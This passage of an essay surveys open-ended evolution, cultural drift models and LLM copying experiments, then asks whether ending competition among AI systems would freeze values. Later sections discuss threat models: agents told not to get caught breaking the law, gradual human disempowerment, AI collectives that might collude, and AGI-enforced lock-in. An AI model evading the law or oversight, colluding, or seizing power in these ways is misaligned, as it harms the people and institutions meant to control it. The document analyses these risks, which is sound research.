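ASAL, also from 2024, applies a similar idea to artificial life. It uses a vision-language model to judge how interesting videos of simulated worlds are, according to Akhtyrchenko, Katsnelson and Ustyuzhanin (2026) in *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence*. They object that such judges are black boxes with no connection to physical theories of complexity, and in June 2026 they proposed an explicit formula instead.

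The calculation follows many particles, or sites on a grid, through a series of short time windows. For each window, it finds the average difference between the ways two randomly chosen particles move. This number, the heterogeneity, is zero if all particles move alike. The formula then measures how the sequence of heterogeneities changes when it is averaged over longer and longer stretches of time. In simplified form, and leaving out a small constant:

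score = average over r of |h<sub>r</sub> − h<sub>2r</sub>|<sup>2</sup> / |h<sub>r</sub>|<sup>2</sup>

Here h<sub>r</sub> is the sequence averaged in blocks of r windows, and |·|<sup>2</sup> is the sum of the squares. To subtract the coarser sequence, the program repeats each of its values so that both have the same length. Three sequences of four windows with the same average heterogeneity get different scores:

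| Heterogeneity | From blocks of 1 to 2 | From blocks of 2 to 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A permanent mixture of fast and slow particles scores zero. To score highly, a world needs internal differences that appear and disappear on several timescales.

Akhtyrchenko and colleagues searched for rules that maximise this score and compared them with random rules. The optimised rules scored higher in 9 of 10 comparisons in Flow Lenia and in all 7 in Particle Life++, a world of interacting particles. This shows only that a search can raise the score. In a more informative test, they restarted Flow Lenia many times from the same saved moments. In all ten runs, moments with high heterogeneity led to more widely diverging futures than those with low heterogeneity.

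They had also planned to show that their formula yields worlds as rich as those found with neural judges, but they did not find a way to measure this and made no direct comparison with ASAL. A neural network still helped to evaluate the results, because they used a fixed image-recognition network to compare the futures of a world, as ASAL does. In a calibration test, the formula also gave a score of almost zero to a single blob that moved coherently, although the gliding shapes in Lenia are among the patterns that people find most lifelike.

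An explicit formula is easier to inspect than a neural network, but using it this way brings back a fitness function.

### Frozen judges and judges that learn

The formula and the language models in these experiments are frozen judges, because nothing they judge changes their standards. Their verdicts can still change. OMNI's judge receives an updated list of what the agent can do, so it can judge a task boring once the agent has mastered a similar one. OMNI-EPIC's judge compares each task with a growing archive. Both models' standards for what is interesting still come from the human writing they were trained on.

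A language-model judge may be least reliable when something is really new. If Kumar and colleagues are right that large models have fractured representations, the damage would be greatest where training data are sparse, at the edge of what people already know. Earle and colleagues also found that the model kept returning to a clear favourite, even when random selections gave it a more varied set of pictures. They call this "stubborn favoritism".

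A judge that learns from what the system produces could avoid a fixed standard, but value drift might leave it with no standard at all. Suppose a judge scores melodies higher the closer they are to an ideal length of 100 notes, and the program breeds from the highest scorers. If the judge is frozen, lengths stay near 100. Suppose instead that the ideal moves after each round to the average length of the melodies just selected, and that chance puts this average one note above or below the old ideal. The ideal is typically about 20 notes from where it started after 400 rounds, and about 50 after 2,500, because nothing returns it to 100. If copying errors add notes more often than they remove them, the ideal rises steadily, and the judge ends up giving high scores to whatever the errors tend to produce.

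Earle and colleagues' memory tests show how a judge's earlier choices can narrow its later ones. With no memory, the model published many duplicates, and visual variety was 0.527. Variety rose to 0.614 when the model could see one previous step but fell to 0.512 when it could see ten, and several of the ten-step runs filled up with nearly photorealistic soda cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suggest that the model was reinforcing goals it had already set itself. Variety recovered to 0.595 when the model could see the whole session, but in that setting they also asked it to explain why its picture was novel. The model's weights never changed and its memory ended with each session, so the tests show feedback only within a session and don't show how a judge that learns would drift over the long term.

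AURORA comes closer to a judge that learns, because it keeps revising what counts as different. But its measure of quality stays fixed, which limits how far the collection can drift.

Picbreeder's visitors learned as they browsed, but they also brought standards from outside the site. They could recognise a skull or a car because they had seen skulls and cars elsewhere, and trends among the site's pictures could not change what those things look like. This may explain how their tastes could shift without the archive filling with noise, although nobody has tested it.

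Momennejad and Raileanu suggest that an agent should count something as interesting if it supplies a new building block, or a new way of combining old ones, that lets the agent do more. This standard would change with the system and would not depend on a fixed record of human taste. But it would not ensure that the results were worth having, because a new ability can be useful for purposes nobody would endorse.

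Designers could also freeze the judge and occasionally replace it with a newer model, so that its standard followed human taste instead of the system's own output. But a newer model is not necessarily a better judge. In Earle and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it fixated more on perfecting particular pictures.

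## Cultural change by copying, in human groups and among language models

Picbreeder's visitors bred the pictures they liked. People also copy many names, words and habits from others without thinking them better than the alternatives. Researchers have studied whether a culture based only on this kind of copying would keep changing or settle down.

### Copying at random

*Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) describes the neutral model, which anthropologists borrowed from population genetics. The model has N agents, each with one variant, such as a name or a pottery motif. In every round, N new agents replace the old ones. Each new agent copies the variant of a randomly chosen agent from the previous round or, with probability m, invents one that nobody has had before. The model works like the fair draw among all melodies, except that new variants come from invention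 instead of copying errors.

To see how much variety the model maintains, take two agents and trace their variants back through earlier rounds. In each round, there is a chance of 1/N that both lines lead to the same agent, and a chance of about 2m that one of the two variants was invented at that point. The agents share a variant if the common source comes first, which has a probability of about

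(1/N) / (1/N + 2m) = 1/(1 + 2Nm)

With 1,000 agents and an invention rate of 0.01, this probability is 1/21, or about 0.048. A population with 21 equally common variants would give the same probability, so this one has 21 "effective" variants. The actual number is roughly 80, but most are rare. In an average round, agents invent ten variants and ten disappear, so the amount of variety stays roughly constant and each variant lasts about eight rounds on average.

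| Invention rate, with 1,000 agents | Chance that two agents share a variant | Effective variants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.048 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 1, after about 2,000 rounds | 1 |

At the lowest invention rate above zero, nearly everyone has the same variant most of the time. An invention appears about every ten rounds and has a one in 1,000 chance of eventually taking over, so the dominant variant changes about once in 10,000 rounds. Without any invention, one of the original variants takes over in about 2,000 rounds, and nothing changes after that.

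However, the model meets Standish's definition of open-endedness only because it assumes that agents never run out of inventions. These inventions are also unconnected to earlier variants, so no variant can serve as a stepping stone to another. The model leaves open where new ideas come from and whether they build on each other.

### Names, pots and patents

*Drift as a mechanism for cultural change* (Hahn and Bentley, 2003) compared the model with the 1,000 most common boys' and girls' names in the United States in each decade of the twentieth century. The data came from a 5 per cent sample of social security cards. First names seem to suit the model because no name works better than another, and parents choose them afresh for each child.

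Random copying produces a few very popular names and many rare ones, although the popular ones have no advantage. The frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the share of names with frequency x is proportional to 1/x<sup>α</sup>, and a larger α means a steeper fall. Hahn and Bentley found exponents between 1.61 and 1.93. They report that the power law accounted for more than 97 per cent of the variation in every decade, though their table gives 96.3 per cent for girls' names in the 1960s. Simulated random copying also matched the data closely.

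This pattern persisted although the names changed greatly. Mildred was the ninth most common girls' name in the 1900s but had left the list by the 1990s. The most common name was then Ashley, which had not been on the list before the 1950s. Hahn and Bentley also followed 99 boys' names that entered the list in the 1910s. Some became much more common and others much rarer, while their average frequency stayed about the same, as one would expect from drift.

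Bentley and colleagues then tried to predict one distribution from another. In their simulations, the exponent was about 1.48 + 0.1042 × ln(Nm), so the ratio of Nm in two groups gives the difference between their exponents. The 1990 census sample contained 4,275 female names and 1,219 male names, a ratio of 3.5, which predicts a difference of 0.13. The actual difference averaged 0.14 in the lists for each decade and was 0.20 in the census that supplied the ratio. The method can only compare groups, because a round of the model has no definite length in time, which leaves the absolute value of Nm unknown.

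Bentley and colleagues also studied 35 decorative motifs on pottery from a German valley settled for over 400 years from about 5300 BC. The number of motifs in use rose and fell with the number of occupied houses, as the model predicts. The model also predicts lower exponents for smaller settlements. For the three smaller ones, it predicted values between 0.91 and 1.01, but the observed values were between 1.08 and 1.12, much the same as in the largest settlement. Bentley and colleagues suggest that potters copied motifs throughout the valley and so formed a single population. This is plausible, since the settlements were close together, but they introduced the explanation only after the prediction had failed.

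Patents fitted the random-copying model less well. Bentley and colleagues analysed 16.5 million patent citations, treating each as an act of copying. Too few patents had only a handful of citations to fit the power law, which held only above about ten citations. The exponents were so high that a simulation would have needed an Nm of around 1.4 million. Patent rules may explain this, because they require inventors to cite relevant patents that would have been forgotten under random copying. Predictions of one exponent from another were more accurate. From the exponent for compact-disc patents, Bentley and colleagues predicted exponents of 3.11 for car patents and 3.70 for all patents, and observed 3.23 and 3.75.

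Herzog, Bentley and Hahn (2004), in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds*, found that drift also explained how the popularity of breeds in the United States varied over 50 years, except for large changes in certain breeds.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

A good fit does not show that people choose at random. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that geneticists have long struggled to tell drift from selection, and that selection in a fluctuating environment can look the same as drift. They still conclude that cultural and economic choices often reflect a "value-neutral" process, which is a stronger claim than the fit supports.

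People's reasons for their choices can cancel out. One couple names a daughter after her grandmother, another wants a short name, and a third avoids the name of a neighbour's child. If these reasons favour no particular names overall, the totals can look like random copying even though every couple had a reason.

The same pattern can arise when people infer what others do instead of imitating a single person. *Words as alleles* shows that when learners acquire a language by Bayesian inference, updating their expectations based on what they hear, the language changes just as it would under genetic drift. This neutral model reproduces the S-shaped curve by which new forms replace old ones, the distribution of word frequencies, and the relationship between a word's frequency and its risk of extinction.

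More detailed data can sometimes rule out drift. Kandler and Shennan (2013) examined how the frequencies of pottery decorations changed in early Neolithic Central Europe and concluded that neutral copying did not adequately describe these changes, although the German motifs had fitted a neutral distribution fairly well.

### What the rare names show

Hahn and Bentley's lists left out every name below the top 1,000. In *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017) use a complete record of the names given to children in South Australia from 1944 to 2013 to show that this omission can change the conclusion.

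They counted how many names parents had used once, twice, three times and so on over the whole period. In their version of the neutral model, agents come and go continuously instead of all at once. A name used once is then almost as likely to spread to a second child as to die out first, so slightly more than half of all names should appear only once. The number of names falls with the number of uses as a power law with an exponent of 3/2, until a steeper decline begins among the most common names. The higher the invention rate, the earlier this decline begins.

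O'Dwyer and Kandler estimated the invention rate at 0.05 for girls and 0.03 for boys. Their formula divides the number of different names by the number of children, so these rates correspond to about one name for every 20 girls and 33 boys. Even with the best-fitting rate, the neutral model produced too many moderately common names compared with names used only once, and too few extremely common ones.

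When they then added a preference for new names, the fit got worse. A bias against new names reproduced the whole distribution, provided that it was strong at first and faded quickly to almost nothing once a second family had used the name.

The result changed when O'Dwyer and Kandler removed rare names from the same record:

| Names kept | What the distribution suggests |
|---|---|
| All | new names have a disadvantage |
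| Those used at least five times in 70 years | no bias |
| In each year, those used at least five times that year | new names have an advantage |

The American evidence for random copying may therefore come partly from looking only at names that had already succeeded. O'Dwyer and Kandler do not claim that Australian parents disliked novelty. They tested only a limited set of values for the bias, and other processes might fit equally well. Most new names might be unattractive for reasons other than novelty, for example, while the few that survive are no better than existing ones.

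Either explanation describes something like a minimal criterion. A new name first has to pass a test, which most fail, and after that its popularity changes mainly by chance. The record would then be an example of a culture that selects among new variants but keeps changing without ranking the established ones.

### Why human culture keeps growing

In the neutral model, every invention is entirely new, whereas people also build on what they have copied. Borg, Buskell and colleagues, in *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, call a culture open-ended if it can keep producing new traits with no limit set in advance. They describe a culture as growing wider when people start new traditions and taller when people modify an existing one step by step.

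Suppose one group catches fish by hitting them with rocks and another by hitting them with sticks. The first group ties a cord to the rock to retrieve it, then connects several cords, and eventually makes a net. The second sharpens its sticks, lengthens them and adds stone tips. Either group could easily have switched methods at the start, but after many improvements, switching would mean giving up most of what it had learned, and work on nets does not lead to better spears. Traditions can still combine, and Borg and colleagues regard recombination as a powerful source of innovation. A car, for example, combines wheels, which reduce friction, with fuel, which releases energy when it burns.

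Borg and colleagues do not require the modifications to be improvements. A tradition can accumulate neutral or even harmful changes, so growth in their sense need not make a culture more useful or valuable.

Borg and colleagues consider human culture the only known culture that grows without such limits. Chimpanzees fish for termites with blades of grass and use sticks to reach distant objects, but according to one theory they mostly reinvent these techniques. Seeing another chimpanzee with a tool draws attention to the opportunity, and the observer then works out a method that any capable chimpanzee could have found. On this view, chimpanzee culture is limited to methods that individuals can find on their own, though Borg and colleagues mention one study that may be an exception. They suggest that people escaped this limit by copying know-how, meaning the parts of a technique and how they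 fit together, probably with help from language and teaching.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, compared human culture with animal cultures, inherited changes in gene activity, and the direct effects of parents on their offspring. They concluded that neither accumulating changes nor copying accurately is unique to people, and that the important difference is the open-ended range of human cultural variation.

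In Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan gives two examples from other animals. Young leafcutter ant queens take fungus from their mothers' colonies to start their own, and over millions of years this fungus has become genetically different from its wild relatives. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex. Morgan argues that such systems eventually reach a limit, perhaps because animals cannot easily imagine long sequences or subgoals. When he makes breakfast for his sons, he has to get out the pots, measure the ingredients, cook and serve, and each of these subgoals has its own steps. People can keep nesting steps, so the range of possible procedures is practically unlimited.

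### Whether groups have to compete

Neither theory requires competition between groups for culture to keep growing. Morgan and Feldman attribute this growth to how people think. Borg and colleagues discuss a proposal that cultural groups have become a new kind of evolutionary individual, shaped by selection between groups, but their own account does not depend on it. They do think selection favoured the abilities behind human culture, such as better social learning. A culture could therefore depend on abilities that arose through competition and still grow without further competition between groups.

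Competition between groups might still help by encouraging people to share what they know. Learning from others without teaching them benefits the learner and harms the others, so those who know something useful may prefer to keep it secret. *From information free-riding to information sharing* (2025) models this problem and finds three possible solutions. People can share with relatives, they can choose partners who share in return, or groups that share can do better than groups that do not. Each can support cumulative culture, so competition between groups is not necessary, though all three solutions involve selection of some kind.

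### When a society's goals change too

In *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, Winters and Charbonneau (2025) examined what happens when new technology has costs and a society's goals can change. Their model has a single society, so no groups compete. It describes the society's technology with one string of zeros and ones, and its needs, problems and goals with another. Longer strings represent greater complexity.

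The fit between the strings is 1 minus the number of single-digit edits needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer string. If the technology is 1011 and the goals are 10111, one insertion makes them equal, so the fit is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The society's resources are then

length of goals × fit − length of technology × (1 − fit)

In this example, they come to 5 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = 3.2. If both strings have the same length, the society has resources left only when the fit is above one half. With strings of 100 digits, a fit of 0.8 leaves 60, while a fit of 0.4 leaves a deficit of 20. A complex society can gain more than a simple one, but also lose more when its technology does not serve its goals.

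Resources determine how many changes the society can try in each generation. A change adds, removes or flips one digit, and is equally likely to affect the technology or the goals. The society always adopts a change that improves the fit. It adopts any other change with a probability that Winters and Charbonneau set separately for technology and goals.

In most cases, the society ran out of resources and stopped changing. Open-ended growth was extremely rare and required enough selection on both technology and goals to maintain the fit, and enough random change to keep disturbing it. In the neutral model, change continues without selection because new variants use no resources and nobody has to make them work.

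Selection also affects the goals. The society can improve the fit by finding better technology for its goals or by adopting goals that its technology already serves. A society that could not cure a disease might come to care less about curing it, and in the model this would improve the fit, as would a cure. The fit therefore does not measure whether the goals are good. Open-ended growth was rare in the model, and it could include value drift.

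### Language models that pass on text

Researchers have also run copying experiments with language models. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez and colleagues (2024) had models pass texts along a chain. Each model rephrased the previous model's text, continued it or used it as inspiration for a new one. The researchers tracked how long, difficult, positive and toxic the texts were.

Biases that had little effect in a single step added up, and the texts tended to move towards certain typical values, which Perez and colleagues call attractors. This tendency was stronger when the instructions left the models more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length.

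Under drift, separate populations would probably settle on different variants, so keeping them apart would preserve some variety. If rewriting pulls every chain of texts towards the same attractor, keeping the chains apart does not stop them from converging. Suppose each rewriting moves a text a tenth of the remaining distance towards the attractor. Two texts that start 50 points apart on some scale are then 45 points apart after one step and about 6 after twenty.

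Models can also resemble each other without any contact. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real questions that have many reasonable answers. They found that a single model tended to repeat itself and that different models gave very similar answers. When they asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, most of the answers fell into two groups, a larger one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

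This similarity undermines the neutral model's assumption that every invention is new. If 1,000 agents could invent only those two metaphors, the population could never have more than two variants, no matter how often they invented. Adding agents would not raise that limit unless they drew on different ideas, as the 1,000 personalities did in the rebuilt Picbreeder.

Agents also lose variety when they gain from agreeing. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired language-model agents and had each choose a name from a fixed list. The agents scored points if their choices matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters. The experiments used four models, three from the Llama family and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in populations of 24 to 200 agents.

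Populations of language models playing a naming game settled on a shared name without central direction. Some names won more often than others even when individual agents had shown no initial preference for them, so the bias arose from the interactions. A large enough minority that always used another name could change the convention. The game rewarded agreement, and agents could choose only from a fixed list of names. The loss of variety therefore does not show that language models would also converge without that reward.

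### Conventions and values

These experiments mostly measured wording and conventions. A population that switches from one arbitrary name to another has not changed what it cares about. A chain of increasingly positive texts is also not proof that the models' values changed, since the models may have a more cheerful default style. To detect a change in values, researchers would have to check whether agents made different choices when those choices required giving something up, and whether the change lasted in new situations. The human records have a similar limit, because names and pottery motifs are weak evidence of their users' values.

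Values are also less likely than names to be neutral. A child called Ashley is no more likely than one called Mildred to persuade others to use her name. But someone who believes in converting others will probably pass on that belief more often than someone who thinks everyone should be left alone. Like the favoured melodies, the first belief would then crowd out the second, even if nobody scored the beliefs and no groups competed.

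## Does the evidence carry over to AI systems that no longer compete?

Some researchers expect AI systems to crowd each other out, much as beliefs that recruit new holders do. One possible remedy is to end the competition between the systems. The artificial life experiments are relevant to that remedy only if their results for robots and pictures also apply to values.

### Selection among AI systems

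Hendrycks starts from the premises that competition may make natural selection a dominant force in AI development and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it.

In a story he calls speculative, Hendrycks imagines companies that adapt AI agents to their own needs. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Law-abiding agents then become less common, even if their developers made no mistake. Even a company that trains a new system from scratch copies some of an older system's traits if it reuses that system's design and data.

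To show that selection does not depend on biology, he cites the Price equation, which splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w × Δz)/W

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is the number of copies it leaves, W is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between the individual and its copies. Cov stands for covariance and E for the average. The first term measures selection, and the second measures change during transmission.

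Suppose 50 of 100 agents are law-abiding (z = 1) and 50 are not (z = 0). If each law-abiding agent leaves one copy and the others leave 1.2 on average, the next generation has 50 law-abiding agents out of 110. Their share falls from 50 to about 45.5 per cent, entirely through the first term. Now suppose a global rule gives every agent exactly one copy, which makes the first term zero. If users remove the constraint from two of the 50 law-abiding copies, the share still falls, to 48 per cent, through the second term.

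Ending competition therefore removes only the first term. Agents' values could keep changing through the second term, which covers everything that makes a copy differ from its original, from copying errors to deliberate redesign.

### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI system sets out to seize it. Economies and states now serve people partly because they need them. In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending is around 70 per cent. If AI does the work, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has little incentive to represent its citizens. Competition drives the change, since companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind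 those that hand decisions to AI.

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to culture. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile personality under the name Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. According to Kulveit and colleagues, models from other companies, such as Llama 3.1 405B, start behaving like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. They suggest this is an early example of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

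They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, and that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI developers were still competing in October 2026, so a world without that competition remains hypothetical.

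### From artificial life to values

The hopeful argument about such a world has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can end the competition over which AI systems spread.
2. Artificial systems can keep producing new forms without that kind of competition.
3. Values and cultures resemble those forms closely enough for the same to apply to them.
4. Ending the competition therefore need not freeze values or culture.

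This argument is a reconstruction. Bostrom argues for something like the first premise, and Lehman and Stanley argue for something like the second, but none of them combines the steps this way.

The conclusion that values need not freeze is weak, because it requires only one possible world in which nobody competes and values still change. A world with random copying and a steady supply of inventions would be enough. People who hope for an end to competition presumably also want values to be likely to keep changing, and want the changes to be good.

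### Ending competition without ending other change

Hendrycks accepts that global coordination could prevent natural selection among AI systems, but he says it would have to be unprecedented. One of his proposals is an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AI systems that restrains any member trying to seize too much power. He compares this to people banding together against a bully. The group can restrain its members only while no single system is stronger than all the others combined, and he warns that the group itself could concentrate power or collude.

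Bostrom's remedy needs a singleton, his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. He thinks a singleton could be a democratic world government and need not impose a single culture. It could protect ways of life that would lose in open competition, for instance by limiting what agents that only maximise their own spread may own. On this view, the authority would control only who can displace whom.

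But the same authority could also stop other kinds of change. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to perfectly preserve detailed specifications of many different values. Institutions run by AGI could then pursue those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

The philosopher William MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Suppose a dominant country wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce the constitution and gives it the power to do so, including control over military and police robots. The country stores copies in several places in case one is destroyed. From time to time, the country reloads the original, which checks that the versions in use have not changed their goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts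 of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

The enforcing AGI's job includes watching for anyone building military AI that is not loyal to the constitution. A ban on new competition would need much the same surveillance, because a single hidden group of fast-copying systems could restart competition. The authority's instructions would determine whether it also blocked new religions or forms of government.

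MacAskill lists several reasons why values have kept changing so far and why each might end. Only some of them involve competition:

| What has kept values changing | What could end it | Does it involve competition? |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful people die | digital minds or much longer lives | no |
| New generations do not inherit their parents' values exactly | designing the preferences of new beings | no |
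| Founders cannot control institutions after their death | constitutions enforced by AGI | no |
| People rebel | loyal AI forces, or citizens designed to approve of the regime | yes |
| Other countries interfere | one global power, or defences that no attacker can overcome | yes |
| New technology upsets plans | a society that has discovered nearly everything | partly |

This list partly supports the hopeful argument, because a regime could end rebellion and war while people still died and children still disagreed with their parents. But an authority that fears new competition also has a reason to interfere with the other sources of change. Anyone who comes to value expansion is a potential competitor, so controlling what new beings value would be an effective way to keep the peace.

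A temporary halt to competition could also become permanent, even if no one planned for that at the start. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity", meaning that a short period of entrenchment can turn into a longer one. A world government that is secure for ten years might use them to develop the means to stay secure for another twenty, and then forty. If each period were twice as long as the one before, seven periods would last 1,270 years.

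A country or company could also end competition by outgrowing everyone else. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* describes a race for unclaimed resources in the solar system, which could give the winner a billion times as much energy as Earth receives in sunlight. A temporary lead in technology would then become permanent without a war, and without any agreement on rules that leave room for other values.

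Predictions about such long periods rest on little evidence. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century. He called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Later work by Finnveden and colleagues fills part of that gap, but it shows at most what would be feasible.

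MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that history could settle down even though it has always been in flux, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot. He is responding to the common objection that this flux will wash out the effects of anything people do now. He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. This is his personal judgement, and he says he is not confident the events will occur.

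### Rules that nothing inside the program can break

The second premise has a problem in every experiment, because the researcher enforces the rules from outside without using any of the system's resources. A robot in novelty search cannot make extra copies of itself, and a planted Chromarian cannot stay in the queue of parents beyond its turn. In a world of AI systems, whoever enforced a ban on competition would be part of that world and would have their own values and a position to defend.

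The time scales are also very different. POET's longest runs lasted 60,000 iterations, while the institutions described in *AGI and lock-in* would last for millions of years. If an experiment is still producing novelty when the researcher stops it, we can't tell how long that would have continued. At most, the experiments support the claim that novelty can continue for a while under rules that nothing inside the system can change.

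### Values that can change the rules

The main difficulty for the third premise is that agents choose the rules according to their values. A robot's final position in a maze can affect the scores of later robots, but not the rule the program uses to calculate them. But people who come to value obedience may change the schools, the laws and the design of new AI systems so that everyone after them values obedience too.

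Some values can also last because the people who hold them choose to make them permanent. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely, and that digital minds will be able to do so even more easily. A religious zealot might then choose to be certain of their faith forever, and a party member might choose unshakable loyalty. In one of his examples, someone adopts a preference to obey a religious teacher and a preference to keep that preference. He adds that people who aren't extremists might make similar choices, because social pressure could push them to make their abhorrence of unpopular views permanent.

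A small model shows how a value could spread without any competition. Suppose that a large population of agents live forever and never copy themselves. In each round, every agent has a one per cent chance of reconsidering its values, and if it does, it picks one of ten at random. An agent that picks any of the first nine can reconsider later, but the tenth includes a wish never to change again. If no agent starts with the tenth value, about 63 per cent hold it after 1,000 rounds and about 95 per cent after 3,000. It spreads because agents who adopt it never give it up, even though they gain no advantage in resources or copies and persuade nobody else to adopt it.

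The maze has no equivalent of the tenth value, because no place a robot can reach stops later robots from going elsewhere. The closest earlier example is the melody program with perfect copying, but there the experimenter would have to switch off variation for every melody, whereas the agents themselves can switch off variation in values.

Unlike melodies, values can respond to reasons. A person may give up a belief after hearing a good argument, even if nobody gains copies or territory from the change. This kind of change does not depend on competition, and the artificial life experiments contain nothing like it. Some people also value being corrected when they are wrong. In the model, however, an agent who values correction can still reach the tenth value by accident and then cannot leave it. A society that wanted to stay open would probably need a rule against making values permanent.

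New generations may not provide enough change either. MacAskill mentions Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older scientists die and younger ones hold better views. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on new minds forming their views without too much interference. Once people can design the preferences of new beings, they may entrench the norms of their time even without a dictatorship, if each makes children or AI systems that agree with them.

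### Whether rules for change already choose values

A society that ended competition and left its values open to change would still need some rules. It might protect certain differences between cultures (a behaviour space), require every community to pass some test (a minimal criterion), or appoint someone to decide which changes are improvements (a judge). Each of these rules could favour particular values from the start.

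There is a good case that modest rules allow nearly everything. The first section's test for melodies, which allows no note more than twice in a row, excludes only about 9 per cent of all sixteen-note melodies. Similarly, a rule that no AI system may multiply at the expense of others excludes some ambitions but does not directly restrict music, friendship or most of religion. MacAskill's account of persistent values also includes values that "contain a recipe for how they might reflect and change over time". In that case the procedure persists, but its results can differ greatly from anything people believe today.

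The case against this starts from the effect of a test over many generations. The melody test, for example, favours melodies that a copying error is less likely to spoil. In a melody made of eight repeated pairs, 14 of the 176 possible single-note errors put three equal notes in a row, which fails the test, so about 8 per cent of copies with one wrong note fail. No single-note error does this to a melody that runs up the scale without repeats, so the test favours scales even though its designer never expressed a preference for them.

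Requiring every community to let its members leave would work in a similar way. Communities with any language, diet or faith could meet the requirement, but those that hold together by keeping their members ignorant of the outside world would lose members and become fewer over time. Many people would welcome this result, but that is a value judgement that the members of those communities would not share.

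Anyone who wants to protect differences must decide which differences count. An authority that guarantees no language dies out, for example, would keep two languages alive even if their speakers had come to live in exactly the same way, and it would do nothing when two very different ways of life within one language merged. If the authority protected ways of life instead, someone would have to define them.

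How much such rules determine the outcome depends partly on how strict they are. In Chromaria, a demanding colour test nearly stopped the world from changing. A judge influences the outcome more than a test does, whether its standards are fixed or change with what it judges. But even a loose test has some influence, because it excludes values that conflict with it.

Citizens could keep the right to amend the rules. That avoids fixing values in advance, but a majority that holds power just once could use the right to abolish it. A clause forbidding this would itself be permanent. There does not seem to be a way to keep every value open to change, including whether to allow further change.

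Some lock-in would then have occurred even if values kept changing, according to the definition that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use. They call a feature of the world locked in when its long-run outcome used to be notably uncertain and is now much less so. For values, this means that powerful actors are very unlikely ever to adopt any from outside a much-reduced set. MacAskill points out that a society could be locked in to a narrow range of paths and still keep changing, for example in a cycle of boom and bust. A fully explored robot maze is similar, since new end points keep appearing but all of them lie within the walls.

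Continued novelty is therefore not evidence against lock-in. Evidence that values remained open would have to show that they could still leave the range the rules had set. The systems that moved beyond their original range in experiments, such as POET with its new courses, did so because their designers had included rules for creating new niches.

### Change that is worth having

Even if values keep changing, the changes may not be good. A process that samples possibilities evenly, as novelty search eventually does, gives little reason for optimism because it reaches good states only about as often as they occur among all the possibilities.

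According to *Summary of William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, one essay in that 2025 series argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target that humanity would have to aim at deliberately, and another argues that humanity may well miss it. If both are right, leaving values open is not enough, because undirected change would hardly ever hit the target. But aiming at it requires some shared idea of what it is, and acting on a mistaken idea with AGI's help could lock in the mistake.

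The economist Robin Hanson criticised MacAskill's treatment of lock-in in an earlier book in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), but agreed that preventing stagnation matters a great deal and endorsed MacAskill's call for more experiments with policies and institutions. Hanson worries more about what happens when cultures change without enough selection.

*Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument* reconstructs the argument from a talk Hanson gave in 2024. Evolution between species produces more adaptation than evolution within a species, and Hanson thinks the same is true of cultures. But selection between cultures has weakened greatly in the last few centuries. There are far fewer cultures, famine and war destroy fewer of them, and most change now happens within those that remain.

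Hanson describes how hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and then to a single culture shared by the world's elites. That culture changes quickly, and its members admire activists who campaign for changes mostly unrelated to adaptation. He calls the result cultural drift. This is broader than drift from random copying, since activists can push a culture steadily in one direction. It is closer to value drift, except that the activists endorse the changes they campaign for.

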